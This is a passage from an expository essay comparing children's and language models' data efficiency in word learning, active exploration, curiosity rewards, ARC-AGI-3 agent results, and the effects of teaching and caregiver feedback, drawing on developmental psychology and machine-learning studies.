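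A shape bias alone can't explain very large savings, either. If each new example rules out half of the remaining possibilities, as in the toy case at the start, narrowing four properties down to one saves two examples per noun. Children would need much more help than that to learn from a handful of repetitions instead of thousands.

### One name for each object

When two-year-olds are shown a ball and a whisk and asked for "the dax", most pick the whisk, because they already know a name for the ball. This tendency, known as mutual exclusivity, lets a child guess what a word means the first time she hears it.

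Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020), in *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience in the mutual exclusivity effect*, combined 146 results from earlier experiments and found that children's tendency to match a new word to an unfamiliar object is strong and grows with age. They then gave a similar task to 154 two- and three-year-olds, who chose the unfamiliar object 84% of the time when the other was familiar. Children with larger vocabularies did better, and once the researchers allowed for vocabulary, age made no reliable difference. In another experiment, giving children more practice with the familiar object's name strengthened the effect. For this skill, then, experience seems to matter more than maturation. But children who guess correctly may not learn the word. In a 2008 study that Lewis and colleagues cite, young children guessed correctly but did poorly when asked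 about the same word five minutes later.

Neural networks tend to guess the opposite, that a new word names a familiar object. *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks* (2019) reported that standard networks did this even after thousands of examples in which every object had exactly one name. Training lowers the probability of any answer that is never correct, and the unfamiliar object is never the correct answer before the new word appears. *Deep daxes* (2020) found that networks do show mutual exclusivity if researchers build it into the training objective or into how the network chooses an object.

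*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 45 small networks, trained only on text from speech to children, for a bias towards giving each object only one name. The networks read sentences such as "there is a ball and a book. that is a ball. this is a" and predicted the next word. A child with this bias should lean towards "book", but naming the ball made the networks more likely to predict "ball" again, in 85% to 100% of cases depending on the network. They had learned this from parents, who repeat themselves a lot. When one of the test nouns appears in the transcripts, it has a 36% chance of appearing again within three sentences. The test is a little unfair, because without a scene to look at, "this" could be the same ball.

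Pictures seem to help networks acquire mutual exclusivity. *The mutual exclusivity bias of bilingual visually grounded speech models* (2025) studied networks that learn from images and spoken words, and found that training in two languages usually weakened the bias. Bilingual children often show a weaker bias too. But images alone don't guarantee mutual exclusivity. In *MEBench*, Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2025) found only a weak effect in several vision-language models of the time, including Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced several times.

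### Training a small network to learn words

Researchers can train a network to learn words quickly rather than wait for it to discover such habits itself. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, using meta-learning on child-sized amounts of text. They took five sentences containing the same uncommon word, such as "ski", and replaced the word with a blank marker. The network read the sentences in order and learned to predict each from those before it. Since the marker stood for thousands of different words during training, the network had to work out its meaning anew from each set of sentences.

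The test gave the network four sentences for each of four words it had not encountered before, then had it choose which word belonged in a new sentence. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Network | Training tokens | Test words from speech to children | Test words from BabyLM text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, trained on speech to children | 5.8 million | 72% | not tested |
| Small, trained on BabyLM text | 7.8 million | not tested | 77% |
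| Llama-3 8B | about 15 trillion | 71% | 78% |
| Llama-3 8B, adapted to the task separately for each test | about 15 trillion, plus a little text from the same source as the test words | 79% | 87% |

So a network can learn to pick up words from four examples after training on roughly two million times less text than Llama, a Meta model released in 2024. But the tie in the first three rows makes the small networks look better than they are. To adapt Llama, Wang and colleagues changed only the numbers that represent two special markers, which suggests that it already had most of the ability but was unfamiliar with the format. A network can also get many items right by matching topics, since a sentence about snow probably belongs with other sentences about snow. Researchers had also sorted the sentences by word. Parents' repetition groups some sentences this way for children, but much less neatly.

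Ordinary pretraining also teaches in-context learning, but only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, according to the BabyLM organisers. That is 55 to 110 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. Frank measured how quickly training changes what a network knows about a word, but not in-context learning, such as how quickly the trained network picks up a new word from a prompt.

### Does a preschooler deserve a pretrained opponent?

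Some people therefore think it is unfair to compare a child with a network in training. The preschooler who learned "ibex" had already had several years of practice with language, so they would compare her with a large pretrained model reading a prompt. Such a model has also had a lot of training, and it can often use an invented word correctly after one sentence.

The usual reply is that the model needed far more experience to reach that point. DeepSeek's model trained on 24 trillion words, more than a million times what a three-year-old has heard. *The data black hole at the center of AI* makes a similar argument against treating pretraining as a fair head start, and adds that pretrained models still need huge amounts of data for each new skill. AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write and grade examples, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt the same task hundreds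 or thousands of times. The essay points out that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

The first part of this reply is right about the data gap. The ability to learn from one example is part of what we are trying to explain, so we have to count the data used to acquire it. But we shouldn't attribute all 24 trillion words to that ability, since it starts to appear after a few billion tokens, and Wang and colleagues trained a narrow version of it with a few million.

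The second part is weaker. Companies want models that are reliable for millions of users, and they can afford to train them far beyond the point where a person would stop, so their spending doesn't show how little data would be enough. The essay also leaves out learning from a prompt. A model can often write programs in an unfamiliar language if the prompt includes the manual.

The model doesn't retain the manual after the conversation, however, so somebody has to supply it again in the next one. A child who still remembers "ibex" a month later can use the word to learn something else, for example when her father tells her that a chamois is like a small ibex.

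## What does a learner gain by choosing its own experience?

A child at the zoo can go back to the ibex, stay until she is bored and ask what it eats. A language model in pretraining gets whatever text the program feeds it next. In active learning, the learner chooses its next example or experience, and for some problems it then needs only a tiny fraction of the data.

### Finding a cut-off

Suppose a machine lights up for any block above a certain weight, and we want to find that cut-off on a scale from 0 to 100 grams. If someone hands us blocks of random weight, we know only that the cut-off lies between the heaviest block that didn't light the machine and the lightest that did. After *n* random blocks, each of these is on average about 100/*n* grams from the cut-off, so getting to within 1 gram takes on the order of 100 blocks.

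If we choose the blocks ourselves, we can start at 50 grams. If the machine lights up, the cut-off is below 50 and we try 25 next. Otherwise, we try 75. Each test halves the range, so after seven tests the range is 100/2⁷, or about 0.8, grams wide. For a hundred times more precision, we would need about 10,000 random blocks but only 14 chosen ones.

We learn nothing new from most random blocks. After 50 of them, the cut-off lies in a range about 4 grams wide, and roughly 96% of further blocks fall outside it. Similarly, one well-chosen yes-or-no question can replace the 14 or so random examples needed to halve a set of rules under the learning-theory formula.

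People get some of this benefit. In 2008, Rui Castro and colleagues asked 33 adults to find the point on a scale from spiky to smooth where alien eggs changed from snake to bird. Those who chose which eggs to test found the boundary faster than those who saw random eggs, though not as fast as perfect halving would allow.

Choosing helps less when answers are unreliable. If 10% of them are wrong at random, each carries at most 0.53 bits of information, and the learner needs about 13 questions instead of 7. Choosing helps much less if the errors cluster near the cut-off, as when a block of almost the right weight lights the machine half the time. Castro and Robert Nowak showed that doubling the precision can then take about four times as many chosen tests, compared with eight times as many random ones.

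For some problems there are no good questions. If a toy is in one of 100 boxes and we can open only one at a time, each empty box rules out only itself. We need about 50 tries on average, whether we pick the order or someone else opens the boxes in a random order.

Halving also depends on knowing that there is only one cut-off. If the machine ignores blocks over 90 grams as well as light ones, a learner who starts at 50 and then tries 25 will never discover this, but one who gets random blocks soon will. A learner also has to know what to ask. A child can ask what an animal is called, but she can't ask for the sentence that would show her which auxiliary moves in a question, because she doesn't know the issue exists.

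### What infants explore

In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson tested whether infants explore things that have surprised them. They showed 110 eleven-month-olds an object that either behaved normally or did something impossible. In one event, a toy rolled down a ramp towards a wall while a screen hid the outcome. When the screen came up, the toy had either stopped at the wall or apparently gone through it. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* describes another event, in which an object disappeared behind one screen and reappeared from behind a different one some distance away.

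Infants who had seen an object do something seemingly impossible then spent more time exploring it, even with a new toy beside it. They were also more likely to learn something new about it, such as a sound it made. Smithsonian Magazine reported that they banged the toy car that had seemed to pass through a wall, but picked up and dropped the one that had seemed to roll across a gap without falling. Stahl regards this behavior as hypothesis testing.

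The banging and dropping are also harder than longer looking to explain by the appearance of the events. Whether appearance explains longer looking is still in dispute, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*. In a later experiment from the same laboratory, infants who saw a hole in the wall no longer preferred the toy that had gone through it. Infants seem to have been interested in the toy because they wanted an explanation, and to have lost interest once they had one.

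A 2017 study by Zi Sim and Fei Xu, from a different research group, also supports this. They showed 13-month-olds two boxes of many-coloured balls. An experimenter appeared to draw balls at random, but those from one box were all the same colour. The infants later spent more time reaching into that box. The Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning* page lists extensions to older children and to surprising social behaviour, but these come from Feigenson's group, so they are not independent replications.

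Infants don't simply prefer whatever is most surprising. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 7- and 8-month-olds animated boxes that repeatedly opened, sometimes revealing a toy. Each of the 42 boxes had its own probability of revealing a toy, from 0 to 1. A simple model estimated the probability of each event from the events before it, and the researchers measured surprise as −log₂ of that probability, just as we measure a language model's error. Each display continued until the infant looked away for more than a second.

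The infants were most likely to look away after very predictable or very surprising events, and least likely to after events with a probability of about 42% (1.25 bits). The effect was small and only just statistically significant. An event one standard deviation from the average was about 5% more likely to lose an infant's attention. The effect was much stronger in a second experiment with three boxes, where the increase was 43% when the model also accounted for which toy tended to follow which. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites similar results for older children.

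This seems to contradict Stahl and Feigenson, whose infants were drawn to impossible events. One likely reason is that an infant learns nothing about the rest of the world from a toy missing from a cartoon box, and she can't investigate it. A car that passes through a wall breaks a rule she relies on all day, and in Stahl and Feigenson's experiment she could pick the car up.

### Pointing, asking and testing

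Infants can point before they can ask questions. In 2012, Katarina Begus and Victoria Southgate found that 16-month-olds pointed at new objects less often if the adult with them had just given familiar objects the wrong names. That makes sense if pointing is partly a request for information. In 2014, Begus, Southgate and Teodora Gliga showed infants of the same age how to use either an object the infants had pointed at or one they had ignored. The infants copied the action more often for the object they had pointed at, although that could be because it interested them more.

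Once children can talk, they ask many questions. Michelle Chouinard counted the questions in 230 hours of conversation between four preschoolers and adults and found about 107 an hour. Roughly 70% were requests for information, which is more than one such request a minute. The sample was small, though, and the four children were talkative.

Preschoolers can also design a test. In 2011, Claire Cook, Noah Goodman and Laura Schulz showed four- and five-year-olds a machine that beads could switch on. Some children saw that all the beads worked, and others saw that only half did. Each child then got a pair of beads stuck together, which switched the machine on. About half of the children who knew that some beads didn't work pulled the pair apart and tried each bead separately. Hardly any of the others did.

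If half of all beads work and a pair has switched the machine on, there are three equally likely possibilities: the left bead works, the right bead works, or both do. Trying one bead alone then gives about 0.92 bits of information, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a yes-or-no test. If every bead works, the test gives no information, so those children had no reason to run it. When the beads were glued together, some children tilted the pair so that only one bead touched the machine, though nobody had shown them how.

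Children's experiments are not always so good. In 1999, Zhe Chen and David Klahr found that children aged about seven to ten often changed several things at once when asked to find out what makes a ball roll further. The bead task, by contrast, had one obvious question, and children had just seen why it mattered.

### The same experience, chosen or received

To find out whether choosing matters in itself, researchers give a second learner exactly what the first one chose. Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis did this with adults learning to sort shapes into categories. When the rule was simple, the people who chose the examples learned more than the people who received the same examples in the same order, perhaps because an example that answers one person's question may not answer another's.

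Richard Held and Alan Hein ran a more drastic version with ten pairs of kittens in 1963. In each pair, one kitten walked around inside a striped drum, and its movements carried the other in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to avoid a drop and to put out their paws as a surface approached. The passengers did not, though they recovered within days once they could move about in the light. They may have needed to learn how their own movements changed what they saw, which Su and colleagues suspected was missing from V-JEPA's training.

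For language, moving about seems to matter less. Many children with spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles, never walk and can reach few objects. In 2002, Alexander von Gontard and colleagues found that such children had normal intelligence on average, and the adolescents did particularly well on verbal tests. So a child can become fluent with very little crawling and grabbing. But these children can still choose where to look and what to ask, so the finding doesn't show that choice is unimportant.

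### Curiosity as a reward

*Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025) argues that intrinsic motivation drives infants' language learning and that current AI largely lacks such active processes. This is true of pretraining, but researchers have been trying to build curiosity into programs since the early 1990s, usually in reinforcement learning. Many games give no reward until the player has completed a long series of correct actions, so researchers add a bonus for exploring.

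A novelty bonus rewards the program for reaching situations it has rarely been in, for example by an amount proportional to 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit. A prediction-error bonus rewards it when the outcome differs from its prediction. A learning-progress bonus rewards it for how much its prediction error has recently fallen.

Suppose a program can watch a blank wall, roll a die, or press any of four buttons on a music box, each of which plays a different tune.

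| | Blank wall | Music box | Die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error at first | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2.6 bits |
| Prediction error after practice | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2.6 bits |
| Total learning progress | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

A program rewarded for prediction error will roll a die forever, because it can never learn to predict the result. This is called the noisy-TV problem. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tested such a program in a virtual maze with a television that it could switch to a random channel. The program often stayed to change channels and moved through the maze much more slowly. Rewarding novelty has the same weakness if the screen shows static, because no picture ever repeats.

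A program that chooses activities by learning progress will leave the die alone, play with the music box until it can predict the tunes, and move on. Progress is hard to measure because the program has to try each activity several times to tell whether its error is falling, and the error can fall for a while by chance even on pure noise.

Kidd's infants preferred middling surprise, which does not show that they were seeking learning progress. Each toss of a fair coin gives 1 bit of surprise, close to the level they liked best, but there is nothing more to learn from the coin once you know it is fair. Francesco Poli and colleagues provided better evidence in 2020 by estimating how much each event would teach an ideal learner. Eight-month-olds were more likely to look away when there was little left to learn.

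### Do language models only pass on what others found?

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, thinks that children find out new things about the world by experimenting, while language models, like writing and libraries, transmit what other people have already found. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik made this argument in 2023. In one of their tests, children and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass: a ruler, a teapot with a round base, or a stove. Children aged three to seven usually chose the teapot. The models of the time did worse, though they were good at saying that a ruler goes with a compass.

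Gopnik (2026) still draws a sharp line between children and AI. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, she uses stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child to explain what she thinks AI can't do. In the traditional stone soup tale, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, but the villagers supply all the real ingredients. In the same way, people supply the text, ratings and questions for language models.

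Her argument was stronger when models only answered questions. They now also work as agents, which take actions, see what happens and decide what to do next. They have also found things nobody could have transmitted to them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that one of its models solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics. Games with unknown rules are a better test of her claim, because a proof is not an experiment.

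### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 such games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, can take up to seven kinds of action, such as clicking on a cell, and isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys, so that players would need only the sort of core knowledge that Spelke describes.

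The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, it gets (*h*/*a*)² of the marks, with a cap slightly above full marks. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and the testers stop an agent after five times the human number of actions.

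ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of 458 members of the public, who got one attempt at each game they played. Each game was finished by at least two players, but only 145 of the 342 attempts at the 25 public games (42%) reached the end. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median performance of the players who completed it, so matching it takes above-average skill.

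Models scored almost nothing when the benchmark came out in March 2026. That spring, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covered an analysis of 160 runs by two newer models, which also stayed below 1%. Scores rose very quickly after that:

| Model | Reported | Standard set-up | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | not reported |
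| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The last column is for runs in which it also kept its earlier reasoning. An agent that forgets why it tried something has to repeat the experiment, which lowers its score. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when it kept its reasoning and could compress long histories. With these changes, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

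ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking objects.

Other systems get models to do this explicitly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have a model write a game's rules as a program and use it to plan moves, much as TheoryCoder does. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% without the method. The public games are easier than the private ones in the table, and the researchers reran games with low scores and kept the better result.

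The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) tests its guesses about a game's rules with a few actions at a time, then records the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, running offline on a single graphics card. None of its weights were trained on the test games, and it has no separately learned exploration policy.

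These results make it hard to argue that language models can only pass on what people have told them. To beat a game with unknown rules in fewer actions than most people, an agent has to choose informative actions and learn from the results. But the foundation warns that companies may train on large numbers of similar games. It suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their colour code without being given it. Such training would make the scores less impressive, though the agents would still have to work out each new game.

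Gopnik's distinction still holds, but more narrowly. The agents had instructions to win a game, while an 11-month-old bangs a toy car without being told to. (ARC Prize gave its human players the same prompt and paid them about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved.) The games are also small, with definite rules and a way to win. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model's symbolic picture of the games impressive, but said we don't know how robust the ability is, and he expects trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

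### Few actions after a great deal of training

The foundation treats fewer actions as a sign of data efficiency, which is reasonable for data from the game itself. But the action count leaves out reasoning steps and anything the model learned beforehand. If GPT-6 Astra was pretrained on about as much text as DeepSeek's model, that text contained more than 100,000 times as many words as a typical 30-year-old has heard. An agent can therefore learn a new game from less data than people need, even if it needed far more data to become able to do so.

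Efficient exploration doesn't require trillions of words, provided the learner gets good expectations from somewhere and keeps track of what it has tried. EMPA, with its handwritten theory of objects, needed no pretraining on text. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with no new training data, just because it could remember its earlier reasoning.

Choosing could explain part of the data gap, but probably not most of it. In the cut-off problem, the learner that chose its examples needed about a fourteenth as much data to reach 1% error. If choosing made each word a child hears as useful as 14 words of ordinary text, a 710,000-fold gap would fall to about 50,000-fold. The reduction for language is probably much smaller, because other people decide most of what a child hears.

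Machines can choose some of their training data too. In 2022, Sören Mindermann and colleagues trained an image network only on pictures that it still got wrong but that a smaller network, trained on separate data, got right. This skips pictures the network already gets right and most mislabelled ones, which a program that selected only for errors would pick. On a million clothing photos from the web, the network reached the accuracy of ordinary training in about one eighteenth of the steps. But it had to process every candidate picture to select which ones to train on, so the method saved much more computation than data.

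## What do parents and teachers add?

Other people can also save a child time by choosing what she hears, because someone who knows the answer can pick better examples than someone who is still guessing. Finding the block machine's cut-off took seven well-chosen blocks, but a teacher who knows the cut-off can show it with two, one just too light to work the machine and one just heavy enough.

### What a helpful example is worth

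Suppose a friend is thinking of a kind of number between 1 and 100 and gives you 10, 40 and 70 as examples. Most people guess multiples of ten. All three numbers are also even, but if she had meant even numbers, it would be quite a coincidence that they all end in zero.

There are 10 multiples of ten and 50 even numbers up to 100. If your friend picks at random from the kind she has in mind, the probability that she gives 40 is 1/10 for multiples of ten and 1/50 for even numbers. Three examples therefore favour multiples of ten by (1/10)³ / (1/50)³ = 5³, or 125 to 1. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who studied this game in the 1990s, calls this the size principle.

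The odds depend on where the examples come from. If a computer draws numbers from the whole range and marks each one as fitting or not, the chance of drawing 10, 40 and 70 is the same whichever kind is right, so the learner finds out only that both kinds fit those numbers.

A helpful teacher's examples are stronger evidence than examples drawn at random. In pedagogical sampling, the teacher chooses examples that will lead the learner to the right conclusion. Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman proposed a formula for this in 2008, in which the teacher's probability of choosing a set of examples is proportional to how strongly that set would make the learner believe the right answer.

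Suppose even numbers and multiples of ten are equally likely at first. After hearing 10, 40 and 70, a learner who assumes the examples are random would give even numbers a probability of only 1 in 126. A teacher with even numbers in mind would therefore nearly always choose examples that rule out multiples of ten, such as 8, 22 and 64. There are 124,000 such sequences, and by the formula she would give 10, 40 and 70 about once in 15.6 million lessons, compared with once in 1,000 for a teacher with multiples of ten in mind.

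| How the three numbers were chosen | Odds for multiples of ten over even numbers |
|---|---|
| At random from 1 to 100, then marked as fitting | 1 to 1 |
| At random from the right kind | 125 to 1 |
| By a helpful teacher | 15,625 to 1 |

In this game, three examples from a teacher make a learner as sure as six random ones would, so teaching halves the data she needs. Teaching reduces the data far more in the cut-off problem, where two blocks chosen by a teacher replace about a hundred random ones. The extra confidence is justified only if the teacher knows the answer and wants to help, and children keep track of who has been reliable.

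When preschoolers learn a word from examples, they seem to consider how the examples were chosen. In 2007, Fei Xu and Tenenbaum taught three- and four-year-olds words for made-up objects. When the experimenter picked three very similar objects as examples, the children usually applied the word only to that narrow kind. When she picked one and the children picked the other two themselves, they more often applied the word to a broader kind.

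### Live and recorded speech

Young babies can distinguish speech sounds from any language, but by their first birthday they have lost much of this ability for sounds their own language doesn't use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse the decline. Over four weeks, nine-month-old American babies came to twelve 25-minute sessions in which a Mandarin speaker read to them and played with toys. A control group had the same sessions in English. The researchers then tested whether the babies noticed a change between two Mandarin consonants that don't occur in English.

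The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the control group 56.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The Mandarin group had heard about 33,000 syllables, a day or two of ordinary talk, and did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives. However, with only 10 babies in the group, the test could easily have missed a difference.

Other babies watched the same speakers on DVD or only listened to the soundtrack. They heard more Mandarin, about 50,000 syllables, but did no better than the control group. A live person evidently made a difference, but the experiment doesn't show why.

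One explanation is that babies pay more attention to a live person. On a five-point scale, observers rated the babies' attention at 3.5 in the live Mandarin sessions, 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. However, the video group learned no more than the sound-only group, despite paying much more attention. Company may also help by making babies more alert. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes a later experiment in which babies who watched foreign-language videos with another baby showed more mature brain responses than babies who watched alone, even though the other baby couldn't have taught them anything about the language.

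Babies can learn some things from recordings. According to *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, babies of 8 to 10 months regained sensitivity to differences between faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and 12-month-olds regained it for foreign musical rhythms after hearing a CD at home.

A recording also can't respond to the child. In 2014, Sarah Roseberry and colleagues taught new verbs to toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. The toddlers learned them from a person in the room and from a person on a video call, but not from a recording of somebody else's video call. Neither the person on the call nor the one in the recording was in the room, so the response must have mattered.

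The timing of a parent's response matters even before children can talk. In 2003, Michael Goldstein and colleagues asked mothers of eight-month-olds to smile at their babies, move closer and touch them. Some mothers did this as soon as the baby made a sound, while others followed a schedule taken from another baby's session. Both groups got the same amount of attention, but only the babies who got timely responses began to babble in more speech-like syllables. In 2008, Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade found that babies picked up the sound patterns of their mothers' replies only if the replies came promptly after the babies' own sounds.

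### Teaching can narrow exploration

Gergely Csibra and György Gergely have proposed that humans are adapted to learn from teaching, a theory they call natural pedagogy. They argue that babies treat eye contact, baby talk and the sound of their own name as signs that somebody is about to show them something, and expect what they are shown to be true in general. If an adult looks at a baby and then opens a box by its lid, the theory predicts that the baby will conclude that boxes of that kind open that way.

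Atsushi Senju and Csibra reported in 2008 that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only after eye contact or baby talk. But in 2018, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues found that babies also followed gaze without such signals. Two attempts also failed to replicate a well-known finding that nine-month-olds remember an object's appearance if someone points at it, but its location if someone reaches for it. Babies clearly notice when someone addresses them, but it is less certain that they expect a general lesson.

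Older children do seem to draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. In 2011, Elizabeth Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions. The experimenter told some of the children that she would show them how the toy worked, then pulled a tube to make it squeak. Other children saw her do this apparently by accident, saw her give the demonstration and then break off immediately, or saw no demonstration. The children who got the full lesson played for less time, tried fewer actions and found fewer of the other functions.

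The same reasoning as in the number game applies to what a teacher leaves out. If only one helpful teacher in ten would demonstrate a single function of a toy that has four, then a lesson about one function makes the odds that the toy has only one, rather than four, ten times higher. The inference was sensible but wrong for this toy. Children who saw the teacher break off had no reason to draw that conclusion, since she might have been about to show them more. In a second experiment, children who only overheard an adult teaching another child also explored less.

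Parents can partly avoid this drawback by asking questions. *What did you say?* (Poh, Tombolini and Barak, 2025) cites a study in which children tested more hypotheses when adults asked them questions the adults already knew the answers to.

### Children whom adults rarely address

Children can learn to talk with little teaching. Tsimane children do, although Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues estimated in 2019 that those under four hear less than one minute of speech addressed to them per daylight hour, or under 300 hours by their fourth birthday. Children whom Marisa Casillas and colleagues recorded in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico heard 3.6 minutes of such speech an hour, and they started babbling, saying words and combining them at about the usual ages.

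Children can also learn from teaching aimed at someone else. In 2001, Nameera Akhtar and colleagues found that two-and-a-half-year-olds learned a new word as well when they watched one adult teach it to another as when they were taught it themselves. Children may get better at this where they need it more. In 2009, Maricela Correa-Chávez and Barbara Rogoff found that Guatemalan Mayan children from families with little schooling watched more closely than American children while an adult showed another child how to make a toy. The Mayan children then needed less help to make the toy themselves.

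Speech addressed to children still seems to help them learn vocabulary, and not only in English. In a Yucatec Mayan village, Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow found that the number of words adults addressed to two-year-olds predicted the children's vocabulary a year later, while the number they overheard did not. These studies are compatible if children need little speech addressed to them to learn a language but learn words faster when they get more of it.

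Nicaraguan Sign Language is a more extreme case. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of deaf children together. Their teachers tried to teach them Spanish and lip-reading, mostly without success, but the children pooled the gestures they had used at home. Younger children who arrived in the 1980s learned this signing from the older ones and made it more systematic.

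In 2004, Ann Senghas and colleagues asked Nicaraguan signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a hill. The earliest pupils usually showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, much as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture. Later arrivals usually made one sign for rolling and another for going down, which lets a signer combine either with other signs. Nobody had taught them this, but they did need one another. Deaf children who grow up without other signers invent gesture systems with only some of the structure of a full language.

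Children can learn a language with little teaching, and can improve on the language they are exposed to. Teaching therefore probably doesn't explain most of the data gap, though it may speed up particular parts of learning.

### Teachers for small language models

Researchers have given small language models a teacher in several ways. The 2025 BabyLM competition had a separate track in which a larger model could correct, rate or reply to what a small model wrote. The small model could receive at most 100 million words, including any from the larger model.

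In the organisers' entry, the student continued a passage, and Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the continuation to make it more grammatical and coherent. The student then trained on the corrected text and learned to prefer it to its own version. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry, in which the student wrote stories and Llama rated them for readability, coherence and creativity instead of correcting them.

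| Model | Teacher | Language tasks | Similarity to people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2, organisers' entry | corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2, winning entry | ratings of stories | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, best overall version | none | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

The figures come from Charpentier and colleagues. A teacher made GPT-2 slightly more like people, for example in which words it predicted poorly, but slightly worse at the language tasks. As in the main tracks, changing the network's design helped much more. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, explain that the organisers dropped the separate track in 2026, partly because it attracted few entries and partly because none had beaten the models trained on text alone. Entrants may still use a teacher in the main tracks.

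Feedback helped much more with the task it targeted. After 1 million words of input in the story-rating stage, a model pretrained on 90 million words got better ratings than one pretrained on 500 million words without feedback. Mayer Martins and colleagues equate 1 million words of interaction with 410 million words of pretraining. But the longer pretraining only repeated the same 90 million words, so the feedback replaced about four and a half rereadings, not new text. The 1 million words also exclude some 20 million that the student model wrote itself. Llama both supplied the rewards and judged the results, so part of the improvement may be specific to how Llama rates stories.

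The student also had to know some language already. A model pretrained on only 20 million words learned to earn a bonus by writing longer stories, but the stories' ratings stayed near zero.

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) tried to make training more like a conversation. They trained a model on 10 million words of short exchanges between children and caregivers. It picked the child's real reply over an unrelated one 64% of the time, compared with 58% for the organisers' model that had learned from corrections. Further training on pairs of real and unrelated replies raised this to 68%, but four kinds of reward for good replies did not improve its choices. On BLiMP, the broad grammar test, the model scored only 56%, compared with 72% for the organisers' model, which had trained on a larger and more varied body of text.

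Adding the questions that parents ask doesn't reliably help either. Poh and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write simple questions and answers about the training text, and removed enough of the original to keep the total at 10 million words. The average BLiMP score fell from 62.1% to 59.5%. Scores rose by about a point on two kinds of item related to questions, but fell from 83% to 68% on items testing words like "every" and "most".

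### Learning from how parents reply

Parents rarely correct grammar, but their ordinary replies may contain hints about it. A parent may say "what?" because a child's badly formed sentence was hard to understand. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, tested how useful such hints are. They trained a network on real conversations to predict how an adult would respond to a child's sentence. They then rewarded a small language model for producing sentences that the network predicted would get a certain response.

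| Response that earned the reward | Change after 1 million words of pretraining | Change after 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence frame ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| No request for clarification, such as "what?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgement, such as "okay" | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Warmth, such as "that's amazing!" | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Staying on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

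The changes are in the estimated probability that a sentence the model produces is grammatical. The changes for acknowledgement are small enough to be due to chance. Reusing the child's frame probably works because adults are more likely to reuse a well-formed phrase, so parents could help without meaning to teach. Rewarding the model when the adult stays on topic may backfire because adults often repeat a child's mistake in corrected form. If a child says "he goed home" and her father answers "yes, he went home", the reward encourages "goed".

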